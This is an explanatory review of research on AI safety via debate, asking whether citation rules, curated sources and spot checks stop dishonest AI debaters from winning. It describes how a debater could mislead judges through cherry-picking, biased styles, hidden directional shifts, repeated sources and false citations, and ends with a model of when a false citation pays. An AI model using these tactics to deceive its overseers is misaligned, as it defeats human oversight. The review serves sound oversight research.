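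Even a judge who sees both sides of the evidence may disregard one of them, as in Xu's tests. In one example, the evidence refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen) in healthy people, but included a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. The dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%. Xu also tested individual judges. In a fresh conversation, two of them recognised that the evidence was two-sided in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side. A debate judge has to choose a side, so the equivalent mistake would be too much confidence in the choice.

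The honest debater is weakest when the missing evidence was never published. If the 16 studies in the example that found no effect had gone unpublished, a search would turn up only the four that found one, all supporting the wrong answer. The honest debater could say that unpublished results probably exist but would have nothing to quote, and a rule that discounts claims without a source would weaken that argument further.

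Any debater, honest or dishonest, can accuse the other of hiding evidence. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled court cases in which one party questions the other to persuade the court that the other withheld evidence. They found that such questioning makes verdicts worse unless the court has suitable safeguards. A judge who asks debaters how many studies exist should therefore want a list that someone can check, and should not treat a hesitant answer as proof of concealment.

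There is some evidence that people respond to corrections. After the standard model in Costello and colleagues' study argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims. Participants' belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. But as in Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants learned of the error from the researchers, not from a debater who wanted to win. The correction also rebutted false statements, which a debater who cherry-picks carefully would rarely make.

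### Style in debates with shared evidence

Debaters who share the same evidence can still choose how to present it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presentation alone can change verdicts. AI debaters argued about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, with one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and instructions not to invent facts or bring in outside evidence.

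Each debate had six turns, in which the debaters took turns to describe the case, make their accusations and reply. Besides an ordinary version for each story, the researchers produced versions in which one side used a style aimed at a known weakness in human judgment:

- **Anchoring** places favourable information early, so that it colours what follows.
- **Verbosity** makes the argument longer.
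- **Fallacies** are faulty inferences that sound reasonable.
- **Jargon** is technical language that adds no substance.

They applied each style to each side in two variants, which gave 68 debates:

4 stories × (1 ordinary version + 4 styles × 2 sides × 2 variants) = 68

The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effect was 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

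The styles helped whichever side used them, so they don't inherently favour the wrong answer. If only the dishonest debater used them, an effect of this size would raise the false side's win rate by about nine points. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if both debaters used them.

Liu and colleagues kept a styled debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the styled side and none away from it, so the same styles would probably have less effect without this selection. However, a debater trained to win would go through a similar selection. The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not be due to length alone.

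The researchers rewrote only one side's turns in a biased style and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the rewritten arguments. An opponent who could name a fallacy or translate the jargon might reduce the effect. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. This is consistent with such warnings being useful, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected an argument may have been more likely to call it biased.

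Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order was the same in every version of a given story, so the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference may come from speaking order, or the solutions may have been easier to see in one pair of stories.

Among participants who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The researchers didn't assign anyone to do this, so better judges may just have been more likely to talk about physical evidence.

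### Framing that leaves the verdict correct

Selective evidence can also influence a judge who reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints that neglected maintenance is the cause. The debate is not about the cause, so the opponent has little reason to object, but the judge may form a view about whom to blame.

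Their mathematical model uses a more abstract debate about a long calculation. In each round, one debater reports the probability that the next step will have a certain result. The opponent estimates it independently and challenges the report if the two numbers differ by too much. The first debater can add a small amount, Δ, to every honest estimate if some hidden fact is true, and subtract Δ if it is false. When Δ is small enough, the opponent has no grounds for a challenge in any single round, and the first debater's chance of winning hardly changes.

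But the small shifts all point the same way, so they add up. Holland and colleagues prove that the information they carry about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to:

*h* × min(1, Δ²*T*)

Here *h* is the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact, and *T* is the number of rounds. If the debater halves each shift, four times as many rounds give the same guarantee.

A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average deviation over a run of rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a consistent shift remains. A run of 100 rounds can expose shifts about ten times smaller than a single round can. If the claim under debate is true, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time under this check, but one who makes detectable shifts wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do more checking.

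The theorem concerns how much information the debate record contains, and doesn't show that a judge would notice that information or form a false belief. Web citations are also very different from probability reports. Still, a citation rule could include a similar remedy by letting an opponent object to a pattern of citations. In the bridge debate, the opponent could point out that nine of ten sources concern maintenance, even if each is a fair source for the claim that the bridge is unsafe. The false-side win rate would not reveal this problem, because the right side wins.

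### Which sources AI models believe

When citations conflict, the judge has to decide which source to trust. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 openly available AI models make this choice. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, organisation or other subject, and measured how its answer changed when they named a source for each table. Because the facts and sources were invented, the models could not rely on what they already knew.

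Overall, the models favoured government agencies, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 also preferred information attributed to any of these sources over information with no source. This order is a reasonable default for many factual questions, but it doesn't depend on whether a particular agency or newspaper is right.

Repetition could overturn the models' preference for a government agency's table over a social media user's. When the user's table appeared twice and the agency's once, all the models favoured the user's version. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When the researchers instead named two users above a single copy of the table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the agency's version. Repeated text evidently influenced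 the models much more than additional support did.

A debater could exploit this by citing several websites that carry the same press release. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. With extra training and a similar instruction, one small model became up to 79% less sensitive to repetition. A simpler precaution in a debate would be to merge duplicate passages before the judge sees them, although a program might miss reworded copies.

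The sources an AI judge says it trusts do not reliably predict its verdicts. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when answering questions. They tested fairly small models that are now dated and did not let them reason step by step, so current judges may handle conflicts between sources better.

### Curated collections and open web search

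One way to keep poor sources out is to restrict debaters or judges to a vetted collection. The results in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) seem to support this strongly. The researchers asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale used by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and compared the models' ratings with PolitiFact's own.

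They scored the models with a measure called F1, calculated for each of the six ratings and then averaged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the rating "True", precision is the share of the model's "True" ratings that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's "True" claims that the model also rates "True". Without search or other help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1, and models designed for step-by-step reasoning did little better.

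DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the results varied widely between models. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a page. Curated summaries of PolitiFact articles raised scores by an average of 233%, and the best score was 0.90. The summaries added a further 0.16 and 0.24 to the scores of the two GPT models that already had web search.

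However, each summary in the collection ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, which was the answer the model had to give. The model received six summaries, and 98% of the time they included the one about the claim in question. It could therefore score well by finding that summary and copying the rating. Web search sometimes led to the same answer, and GPT-4o linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses. The gap between search and the collection mostly shows that models do better when they reliably receive the answer, and is weak evidence about the value of good sources when nobody has settled the question.

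Debate is most useful on unsettled questions, and no curated collection can include a verdict on those. A collection could still hold the relevant studies and exclude sales pages, but DeVerna and colleagues did not test how much that would help. They also caution that such collections are hard to build because they must cover many subjects, stay current and deal with conflicting evidence.

### Who draws up an approved list

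An approved-source list is easier to maintain than a collection, because its maintainers vet only publishers and debaters choose the individual pages. It would stop a debater from citing an anonymous blog or a company's promotional site. But the people who draw up the list gain influence over every debate that uses it, and their choices will be contested.

DeVerna and colleagues show how this could happen in politics. They checked the sites that GPT models cited against reliability scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites, and data on which party's supporters share each site on Twitter. The cited sites tended to have high reliability scores and left-leaning audiences. This pattern could reflect bias in the models or in search, or a real association between accuracy and political leaning in the available sources. A list based on the same scores would probably have a similar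 slant, and judges on the right might distrust it even if every rating were fair.

Official sources can be wrong too. Schuster and colleagues think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that special interests can capture or lobby those institutions. They add that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the institutions that drown them out. If a list of permitted sources includes agencies and major newspapers but not those people's own accounts, a debater arguing their side may have no evidence it is allowed to cite.

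The same can happen with research. In the earlier example of 20 studies, the four could be right and the other 16 wrong because those 16 all relied on the same faulty instrument. If the approved list covers only the journals that published the 16, the judge will see three studies for the wrong answer and none for the right one. Without the list, the judge would have seen a tie, and the debater with the right answer could have quoted the study that exposed the fault. Reporting the total wouldn't help either, because 16 of the 20 studies support the wrong answer.

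The risk is smaller if the judge sees a reliability rating beside each citation and the debaters can challenge the rating. A debater can then still present a true minority finding and explain why the majority is mistaken, though a judge who relies heavily on the ratings may ignore the explanation. A list of banned sources, such as sellers of the product under discussion, also excludes less than a list of approved sources does. But it is easier to evade, because a seller can pay for a study and have someone else publish it.

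## Does grounding make the false side win less often?

Cherry-picking and bad sources would matter less if a citation requirement still made debaters with the wrong answer lose more often. Researchers could test this directly by holding the same debates with and without the requirement and comparing how often the false side wins, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. The closest experiments either gave sources to every debater and varied something else, or gave AI fact-checkers retrieved evidence without testing a requirement to cite it.

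### Debates on COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues gave every debater sources to cite. The debates drew on claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o screened the claims for qualities such as having a plausible wrong answer, and the researchers then chose 121 by hand. One claim is that pregnant women with coronavirus have an increased risk of severe illness, and another is that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients.

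For each claim, the researchers collected the top 15 Google results. Pages supporting the right answer were easy to find, but finding misleading ones often meant searching unreliable sites or looking further down the results. This supports the idea that the true side has more to cite. However, the researchers did the extra searching themselves and gave the results to the debaters, so a debater defending the wrong answer didn't have to find sources. A citation rule might hurt the false side more if that side had to do its own searching.

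Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, and a human judge could comment or ask questions in each. The debaters used separate tags to mark their key evidence and the web address it came from. Their instructions made winning the main objective, ahead of "absolute honesty". The judges couldn't open the sources, so they had to rely on what the debaters wrote. The consultant was also GPT-4o and used the same kind of sources and tags.

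The judges were 68 American adults. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They gave a verdict before and after each session. The share of wrong verdicts fell from 36.8% to 29.9% across 448 debates, but rose from 38.6% to 40.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

Judges reached wrong verdicts about ten percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the gap among sceptics could be due to chance. Because consultants cited sources just as debaters did, the experiment can show the effect of adding an opponent when everyone cites, but not whether citing helps.

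The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, keeps these figures and adds human debates about climate change. In that version, Rahman and colleagues report an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point advantage was on COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate claims was only about 4 points.

### What an opponent adds when everyone cites

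The 40.0% for consultancy includes sessions in which the consultant argued for the right answer, but the results Rahman and colleagues report are detailed enough to separate these out. Consultants argued for the wrong answer in 230 sessions. In 90 of these, the judge already believed the wrong answer, and 73 still did at the end. In the other 140, the judge started out right, and 71 switched to the wrong answer:

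false-side win rate in consultancy = (73 + 71) / 230 = 144 / 230 ≈ 63%

The same calculation for consultants with the right answer gives the second row of the table.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judges wrong before | Judges wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant with the wrong answer | 230 | 39% | 63% |
| A consultant with the right answer | 218 | 38% | 16% |
| Both sides, in a debate | 448 | 37% | 30% |

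The false side won 63% of the time when it could cite sources and had no opponent. That is well above the 40% that Michael and colleagues found for human consultants in closed-text sessions, although the tasks were very different. When the false side faced an opponent who also had sources, it won 30% of the time. When a consultant had the right answer, though, only 16% of judges were wrong, and adding an opponent to argue for the wrong answer nearly doubles that. But a judge can't tell in advance whether a consultant is right, and if half of all consultants are wrong, the judge does better with a debate.

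Consultants with the right answer were also more persuasive, even though both kinds of consultant had sources and no judge could open them. They changed the minds of 62 of the 83 judges who started out wrong (75%), while consultants with the wrong answer changed the minds of 71 of the 140 who started out right (51%). Citations may have contributed to this advantage if the true side's citations were visibly better. But it could equally come from the arguments or from what judges already knew, and only sessions without citations could separate these explanations.

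Judges with mainstream views were misled more often than sceptics. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer won 71% of sessions with mainstream judges (85 of 119) and 53% with sceptics (59 of 111). Perhaps people who trust scientific institutions more readily believe an argument that cites a study, in which case citations would do them the most harm. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and with only 34 people in each group, a few unusual judges could explain much of the difference.

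Rahman and colleagues also measured how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges who heard one adviser with sources would have scored better by reporting 50% every time. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20 points on a 100-point scale with consultancy and by about 10 with debate. This is consistent with citations adding unearned authority, but a fluent adviser without citations might have the same effect.

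Some of debate's advantage probably comes from how the researchers chose the judges. All 68 took part in consultancy first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful than average and had already had practice. Judges started with about the same accuracy in both parts (63.2% in debate and 61.4% in consultancy), so the debate judges were not much better informed, but careful readers may learn more from an argument.

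AI judges were not selected this way, and debate did better than consultancy with every type of AI judge that Rahman and colleagues tried. The gap was largest, at 19 points, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Strong and weak consultants influenced this model equally in consultancy, which suggests that argument quality had little effect on its judgments.

The debaters rarely attacked each other's reasoning, although the case for a citation rule depends on a more aggressive opponent. Two AI models classified the debaters' persuasion strategies, and a strategy counted only if both models detected it, so the counts may leave out some criticism. Debaters presented conflicting evidence on about 67% of the claims but pointed to inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7% to 8%. They seem to have mostly answered a citation with another citation, which gives a judge who can't open either source little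 basis for choosing between them.

### What counted as verified evidence

Rahman and colleagues used the word "verified" more loosely than Khan and colleagues, whose program checked each quotation against the story. Rahman and colleagues told some AI judges that evidence was verified if the debater had supplied both a highlighted phrase and a web address. A debater could meet this definition by highlighting an invented finding and adding the address of any page in the pool.

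A text-matching program would have helped little here anyway. The researchers told some debaters to put each point in their own words and to highlight only a "key insight" of five to ten words. Also, Google's results show only short extracts, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them to give the debaters enough to cite. They took care that the expanded versions reflected the originals, but a debater who copied the supplied text exactly might still have attributed words to a page that doesn't contain them.

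The experiment therefore tested citations that nobody verified. The only safeguard was the opponent, who had the same pool of supplied text and no access to the original pages. The experiment can't show what would happen if a program, a judge or an opponent checked those pages.

Not all AI judges received the same instructions, which accidentally produced something close to a test of a stricter citation rule. Ordinary GPT-4o judges were told only to consider how well the debaters used their sources. Other GPT-4o judges had a "persona" and imitated one of the human participants, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were also given the definition of verified evidence and told to challenge claims without a proper citation.

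| AI judge (GPT-4o) | Instructions on citations | False-side win rate in debate |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Consider how well debaters use sources | 30.2% |
| Persona, unknown to the debaters | Challenge claims without a citation | 22.7% |
| Persona, known to the debaters | The same, and the debaters had stricter rules too | 21.5% |

Rahman and colleagues credit the personas with the improvement, but the citation instructions changed at the same time and could explain some or all of it. A simple test would be to give the stricter instructions to a judge without a persona. If the false side's win rate also fell by seven points there, that would be the best evidence so far that a citation rule helps an AI judge that can't open the sources.

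### Fact-checking with and without retrieved evidence

Experiments on automated fact-checking vary the evidence. In many of these systems, "debate" means that several AI agents discuss a claim, change their minds when persuaded and settle on a joint answer. Better evidence should help everyone in a cooperative discussion like this, but in AI debate the side with the wrong answer can use it too.

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ED2D, a fact-checking system that falls between the two. Two teams of four agents debate each claim, one assigned to argue that it is true and the other that it is fake. One team is always defending the wrong answer, so the system's error rate is also its false-side win rate. But every agent is a copy of GPT-4o, none has been trained to win, and the system compresses the debate into a shared summary.

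A debate in ED2D has an opening, a rebuttal, a free debate, a closing and a judgment. The evidence comes in at the free debate:

1. GPT-4o picks out up to five important people, things or relationships in the claim.
2. The system searches Wikipedia for them and retrieves the most relevant passages.
3. GPT-4o labels each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral.
4. The teams use the passages that suit their side, and the neutral ones go to the judges.

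A panel of AI judges then scores the teams on five qualities, including factuality and the reliability of their sources. The two teams' scores on each quality must add up to seven, so they can't tie, and a team with poor sources can win on reliability if the other team's sources are worse.

One debate was about whether flushing a toilet with the lid up releases germs into the air. The team arguing that it does cited Wikipedia's account of the fine droplets that flushing produces. Its opponents replied that nobody had shown that the droplets cause disease, which was a fair point but didn't address whether flushing releases germs. The judges sided with the team that had cited evidence.

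Han and colleagues compared ED2D with an earlier version that has the same stages but no retrieval. They also tested four simpler methods with and without similar evidence. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts, first without evidence and then with it. Snopes25 contains 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined between January and June 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. Weibo21 contains about 4,800 items from Chinese social media, and FakeNewsDataset contains 932 news stories.

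| Method | Snopes25 | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, answering directly | 40.0 → 30.6 | 32.9 → 25.7 | 33.7 → 26.7 |
| One model, reasoning step by step | 33.3 → 32.0 | 26.0 → 21.8 | 27.7 → 24.6 |
| One model, revising its own answer | 35.0 → 30.7 | 23.7 → 21.8 | 26.3 → 24.9 |
| Simple debate between two agents | 31.5 → 29.3 | 23.0 → 21.5 | 25.2 → 22.8 |
| Staged debate (the last figure is ED2D) | 25.9 → 22.1 | 17.8 → 16.4 | 18.4 → 15.6 |

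Evidence reduced errors in all 15 comparisons. In the staged debates on Snopes25, the false side's win rate fell by 3.8 percentage points, or 17 more correct verdicts out of 448. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but the rate also fell on the other two datasets, so the effect is probably real.

The false side won less often with evidence, both when defending false claims and when attacking true ones. The accuracy figures imply that, in the staged debates on Snopes25, it won on 59 of the 252 false claims and 57 of the 196 true ones without evidence, and on 49 and 50 with evidence. Even with evidence, it succeeded more often at attacking true claims (26%) than at defending false ones (19%). This may be because raising doubts about a claim is easier than finding support for an untrue one, but the two groups of claims may also have differed in difficulty.

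A single model answering directly gained much more from evidence than the debates did. Its errors on Snopes25 fell by 9.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the simple debate and 3.8 for the staged one. It had the most room to improve, but its errors also fell by a larger proportion (23%, compared with 7% and 15%). One explanation is that arguing already brings out much of what the model knows, so retrieved passages add less. Another is that, in a debate, the passages also help the side with the wrong answer. In ED2D, the retrieval system sorts the evidence by side, so a team with a weak case doesn't have to search for passages to quote.

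On Snopes25, the method used to reach a verdict mattered more than whether the model had evidence. The staged debate without evidence made fewer errors than any of the simpler methods with evidence. It also required far more computation, since each verdict involved eight debaters and a panel of judges. Evidence made little difference for the model that reasoned step by step, which detected 69.4% of the false claims with evidence and 71.0% without it.

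These results show that grounding helps a fairly capable judge somewhat, but they can't show what a citation rule would do. Han and colleagues varied whether the system had evidence, but didn't test whether making the agents name their sources changes the outcome. The judges were also as capable as the debaters and received some of the evidence directly. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the judges being better informed, and that part would have occurred even if the debaters had ignored the evidence. In an ordinary debate, a judge who knows less than the debaters and can't open the sources gets all the evidence from two parties who want to win.

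As with the PolitiFact summaries, the evidence may also have included the verdict in some cases, since Wikipedia sometimes reports that a rumour is false.

Han and colleagues also tested how ED2D's debates affected readers, comparing them with articles by Snopes's professional fact-checkers. ED2D's explanations were about as persuasive as the professionals' when it was right, but when it was wrong they could reinforce a reader's false belief, even if the reader also saw the accurate article. ED2D was wrong about 99 of the 448 claims, and in those cases it gave the reader a polished argument, with evidence, for the wrong answer. Grounding can thus reduce the number of wrong verdicts without making the remaining ones less convincing. The false-side win rate doesn't measure this separate harm to people who act on the verdict.

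### Debates without supplied sources

In the human debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2026, debaters had no pool of sources and argued from their own knowledge and the earlier rounds of the debate. The false side won 42.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% in the COVID-19 debates. If the two sets of debates are comparable, this would suggest that sources cut the false side's wins by nearly a third.

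The same two experiments also support the opposite conclusion if they are compared by how much the judges improved. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the debates had no supplied sources, judges were wrong 58.7% of the time before the debate, and debate reduced their errors by 16.3 points. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate reduced errors by only 6.9 points.

Neither conclusion is sound, because the experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

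| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | COVID-19, on which judges held strong views | Little-known science and technology |
| Debaters | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sources | Supplied for both sides | None supplied |
| Order of speaking | One debater after the other | Both at the same time |
| Judge's part | Could question the debaters | Read a finished debate |
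| Debates per judge | 8.8 on average | 1 |
| Wrong before the debate | 36.8% | 58.7% |
| Wrong after the debate | 29.9% | 42.4% |

The starting points differ partly because Carro and colleagues deliberately included many judges with false beliefs, and a group that starts out mostly wrong has more room to improve. The human sample was also small (the percentages fit a group of 92 judges), so the 42.4% could easily be off by five points.

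Changing only the judge can shift the false side's win rate by more than a citation rule plausibly would. With the same Claude debaters, the false side won 9.6% of the time when GPT-5.2 judged and 21.1% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. Because judges can differ this much, a 12-point gap between two experiments with different people, subjects and debaters is not evidence about the effect of sources.

Carro and colleagues' debates suggest that a citation rule might help the true side more on obscure subjects that nobody has campaigned about. They required each debater to stay consistent with a broader position on the topic. In one example, the debater has to argue that American policy in the 1970s was merely about exploratory research, in keeping with the false position that supersonic aircraft never existed. Almost any encyclopedia would refute that broader position, and few websites exist to promote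 it. If the debater had to cite a source for each factual claim, it would soon have to invent one or misreport a real one. Many false claims about COVID-19, by contrast, have pages written to support them.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would use the same claims, debaters and judges throughout and change only the citation rule. Two conditions would be enough to measure the rule's overall effect. To learn why it works or fails, researchers would need at least four:

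| Condition | Debaters can search | Debaters must cite | Someone checks the citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | No | No | No |
| Search | Yes | No | No |
| Search and citations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checked citations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing "memory only" with "search" would show the effect of grounding, which Han and colleagues tried to measure. Adding a citation requirement to search would show the effect of naming a source, and checking the citations would show the effect of verification. The COVID-19 debates resemble the "search and citations" condition, except that the debaters received their sources instead of searching for them. Nobody has run the neighbouring conditions with the same judges and claims.

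If citations mostly add authority, requiring them without checking them should leave the false side's win rate about the same but make judges more confident, including when they are wrong. If opponents expose bad sources, that rate should fall even without an outside check, as long as each debater can open the pages the other cites. The researchers should therefore record judges' confidence as well as their verdicts, and how often debaters challenge a source.

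The debaters should also do their own searching, with the same limits on both sides. When researchers hand the false side misleading pages, they remove one of the main disadvantages the citation rule is supposed to create. It would be worth recording how often a debater with the wrong answer finds nothing to cite, and what it does then. The claims should cover both subjects that attract organised misinformation and subjects that don't, with separate results for each, because an average over both could hide opposite effects.

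An experiment should assign judges to conditions at random and never show a judge the same claim twice. This would avoid the problem with the COVID-19 debates, where the judges in one condition had more practice and had passed an extra selection step.

The main practical obstacle is the number of debates. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each condition is roughly:

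*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the false side's win rates without and with the rule. If the rule cut the rate from 30% to 20%, about 290 debates per condition would be enough. A cut from 30% to 26%, about the benefit from evidence in the staged debates on Snopes25, would require nearly 2,000. The 448 debates about COVID-19 would have been too few to reliably detect an effect that small. Sessions in that experiment took about 11 minutes each, so 2,000 debates would take about 370 hours of judging per condition. That is expensive but feasible, and AI judges could cost much less.

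A smaller experiment could answer part of the question sooner. Researchers could remove the names and addresses of the sources from half the copies of finished debates, then give the two versions to different judges. The arguments would be identical, so any difference in verdicts would come from how judges react to seeing a citation. This would test whether the mere presence of citations persuades judges in a debate, as has been claimed for chatbot answers. It would not show how a citation rule changes what debaters write.

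Training could change the answer again. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, and the other two experiments used GPT-4o without special training in debate. If developers train debaters to win before judges who never open a source, the debaters will learn to use whatever citations those judges find convincing, accurate or not. The same training should discourage bad citations if the judges open the sources or a program does it for them. The effect of the rule on untrained debaters is therefore only a first estimate, and researchers would have to measure it again after training.

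## Who should check, and does a little checking help?

A judge who opened every source would give debaters a strong reason to cite honestly, but few judges have the time. Opening one or two pages per debate is more realistic, but in the most direct test of this idea, making a few checks left AI judges less accurate than making none.

### A judge with a few questions to ask

A researcher ran this test in 2026 and described it in a forum post. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, history and unresolved problems. The researcher then produced 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Readers had to combine several facts from a description to answer each question. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran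 Confederacy.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It read the finished debate but not the description, and it could not have known about the places from elsewhere because they were fictional. Before giving a verdict, the judge could ask a limited number of questions to an "oracle", another copy of the larger model that had the description. The judge could ask only whether the text supported an assertion from the debate, and the oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

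The researcher ran three debates on each of the 106 questions. Both judges decided all 318 debates with allowances of zero, one, two and five oracle questions, and the larger judge also decided 39 debates with an allowance of 20. The table shows how often the false side won.

| Oracle questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
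| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

When the larger judge could ask the oracle one question, the false side won 28 debates instead of 6. To find out why, the researcher read debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle but wrongly with it.

In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected it. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text said that the Directorate had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle answered "no", which could make an honest debater look like a liar when only the unimportant words "without dispute" were unsupported.

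The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of its cases, it asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took the "yes" as support for that debater's whole argument. The blockade question shows how this could happen. The blockade strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt its own iron while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater points out that the Confederacy kept control of the passes. If the judge asks the oracle about the passes, a "yes" confirms that fact but doesn't show which economy gained.

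### How much weight the experiment can bear

Three debates on the same question tend to be similar, so the 318 debates provide less information than 318 debates on separate questions would. The larger judge's jump from 6 errors to 28 is still probably too big to be chance, but the smaller judge's rise from 59 to 68 with one question could easily be.

The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that 20 questions are better than five or none, because a judge with a true error rate of 7% would still have a reasonable chance of getting 39 debates right in a row.

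The researcher considers the oracle's mistakes mainly a flaw in the experiment, and a better oracle would remove many of them. If a better oracle had prevented 60% of the extra errors, the larger judge's error rate with two questions would have been about 5% instead of 9.4%, still higher than the 1.9% without questions. This is a rough calculation from one unreplicated forum post.

The larger judge also had almost no room to improve, because it was right 98% of the time just from reading the arguments. A check could easily make its verdicts worse. Human judges were wrong in about 30% of the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, so a check could correct far more errors there. But the smaller judge in the fictional worlds didn't improve with checking, even though it had plenty of room to.

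A quick check can also leave people worse off. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, encouraged people to search online while they assessed recent news articles. In one experiment, searching raised the probability of rating a false or misleading article as true by 10.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned poor information. A debate judge who checks a claim on the open web could make the same mistake, although an opponent might point out that the confirming pages are unreliable.

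Other evidence is more favourable to checking. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave AI judges a fact-checking agent to help them choose between long factual answers. The agent brought every judge closer to the correct choices. However, GPT-4o's agreement with the correct choices also ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the prompt and how the researchers read its answer. The task also differed from judging a debate, because every error counts when the aim is to find the more accurate answer, whereas a debater's statement can be accurate but irrelevant.

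A judge could also check only when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a system in which an AI judge first assesses an answer from its own knowledge. If the judge is confident, its verdict stands. If not, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it declines to give a verdict. In the fictional worlds, such a rule might have stopped the larger judge from asking unnecessary questions. But the rule fails if a false citation has made the judge confident in the wrong answer, because the judge won't search. Someone else would also have to decide the debates in which the judge abstains.

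### When a false citation pays

The debates about fictional worlds ended before the judge asked anything, so the debaters couldn't react to the prospect of a check. In practice, a debater who expects checks may avoid false citations. That would protect the judge even if the checks were uninformative, and it is the best argument for checking only a few citations.

Suppose that a false citation adds *g* to a debater's chance of winning if nobody notices it, and costs *L* if someone does. If the chance of detection is *d*, the debater's average gain is:

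average gain = (1 − *d*)*g* − *dL*

The gain is positive, so the false citation pays, as long as:

*d* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

For example, if *g* is 0.10 and *L* is 0.50, the threshold is 0.10 / 0.60, or one in six. If a debater cites 12 sources, one of them false, and the judge opens two at random, the chance of finding the false one is 2/12, which is also one in six, so the debater breaks even. With one check, the false citation would raise the debater's chance of winning by 0.05 on average, and with three it would lower that chance by 0.05.

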